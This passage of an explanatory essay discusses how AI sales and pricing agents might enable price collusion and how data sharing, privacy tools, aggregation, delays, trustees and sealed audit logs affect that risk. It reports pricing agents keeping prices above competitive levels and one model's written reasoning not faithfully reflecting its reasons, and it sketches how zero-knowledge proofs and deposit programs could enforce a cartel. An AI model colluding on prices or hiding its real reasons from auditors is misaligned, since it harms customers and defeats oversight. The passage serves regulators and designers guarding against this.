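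In these cases, landlords could align their rents without talking to each other, and something similar could also happen in supply networks. Suppose five of the eight makers of a part hire the same company to run their sales agents. The company knows the lowest price each would accept. If its system uses one maker's limit when it bargains for another, the five may stop competing even though none of them asked for this. Using the same language model is less serious as long as no confidential data passes through it. Fish and colleagues ruled out that channel in their experiments because their agents' prompts were not used in later training.

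### Why openness helps both partners and cartels

A retailer trusts a supplier more if it can see the supplier's past prices, delivery record and current capacity. A cartel needs much of the same information to find out who has cheated. Suppose three suppliers agree to charge 60 and one secretly offers a customer 54. If every contract goes into a log that all three can read, the other two learn of the discount at once and can retaliate.

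Privacy tools don't automatically solve this problem, and suppliers could use them to fix prices. A zero-knowledge proof could let each supplier prove that it has sold nothing below 60 without revealing its customers or exact prices. The suppliers could also place deposits with a program that pays the others if one of them charges less. Courts won't normally enforce a price-fixing agreement, so members of an ordinary cartel can break it without legal consequences, but this program would penalize them automatically. An operator of such a system should therefore check what its contracts require as well as whether the parties have kept them.

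The best protection is to share information only between firms that trade with each other. A retailer may need to know a supplier's capacity to fill its order, but rival suppliers don't. A supplier that also competes with the retailer can use separate agents for wholesale orders and its own shop, with no shared memory. The purchasing and pricing staff need the same separation, since a manager who reads both agents' reports can pass information from one side to the other.

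### Aggregation, delay, intermediaries and audit logs

Aggregation hides individual firms' data in a total or average. If one of three suppliers cuts its price from 60 to 54, their published average falls from 60 to 58, and the other two know that someone has cheated. In a group this small, that may be enough to start a price war. With 20 suppliers, the same cut lowers the average by only 0.3, which ordinary price changes could hide. The Commission likewise considers aggregated information unlikely to restrict competition unless it comes from a few firms with a large market share.

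Delay weakens a cartel in the same way that slow detection weakens a supplier's reason to be honest. In the market with the two pricing agents, suppose the firms learn each other's prices only from a report that appears k periods late. If δ is again the relative value of next period's money, colluding pays only if:

δᵏ ≥ 0.4

Collusion can survive a delay of up to eight periods at δ = 0.9 and up to 91 at δ = 0.99. A year's delay would be long enough to prevent collusion if firms changed prices every day, but it would do little if they renegotiated once a year. A firm may also notice lost sales before any report appears. In this market, its sales would drop from 36 units to 22 when the other firm undercut it.

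The Commission has treated data more than a year old as historical in some past cases, but it also compares the age of the data with the length of contracts. In a five-year memory deal, a price from 18 months ago may still be in force and reveal what a competitor will pay for another three years. A vendor should exclude such contracts even if the data meet a 12-month rule. Delaying the release of data suits price comparisons and training better than day-to-day coordination, because old data can't help a supplier plan next week's production.

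A neutral intermediary, or trustee, can collect confidential data from several firms and return only a combined result. According to Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements*, competitors can use trustees or "clean teams" in any kind of cooperation. A clean team is a small group that is allowed to see a rival's data but has no part in setting prices. Secure multi-party computation could do a trustee's calculation without anyone seeing the data, but firms would still need to restrict the result, because a recommended price for each firm can align prices even if the inputs stay hidden. A total used to book delivery trucks may be harmless.

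The Commission also warns that a data pool covering much of a market can put firms outside it at a serious disadvantage. It cites a pool of insurance claims whose members held 98% of the relevant Irish market. The pool helped insurers detect fraud, so shutting it down would have harmed honest customers. Letting firms join on fair and open terms is a better remedy, though it also means more competitors share data.

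Audit logs are safest if rivals can't read them, so each firm can keep its agent's prompts and reasoning under seal for an auditor or regulator. But the auditor or regulator can't rely on the reasoning alone. In one experiment described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the most collusive model's written reasoning was open about cooperating but didn't faithfully reflect its reasons. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

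An auditor can learn more by rerunning the agent from a logged state, simulating a rival's price cut, and checking whether the agent responds with cuts that make undercutting unprofitable. The auditor can then repeat the test with another rival or a different prompt. These tests require the original model version and prompt, which is another reason for firms to preserve them. Even when several firms' agents have settled into a common pattern, one firm's logs may show nothing suspicious. Only an authority that can combine sealed logs from all the firms is likely to detect the pattern, and the authority would have to keep each firm's data from the others.
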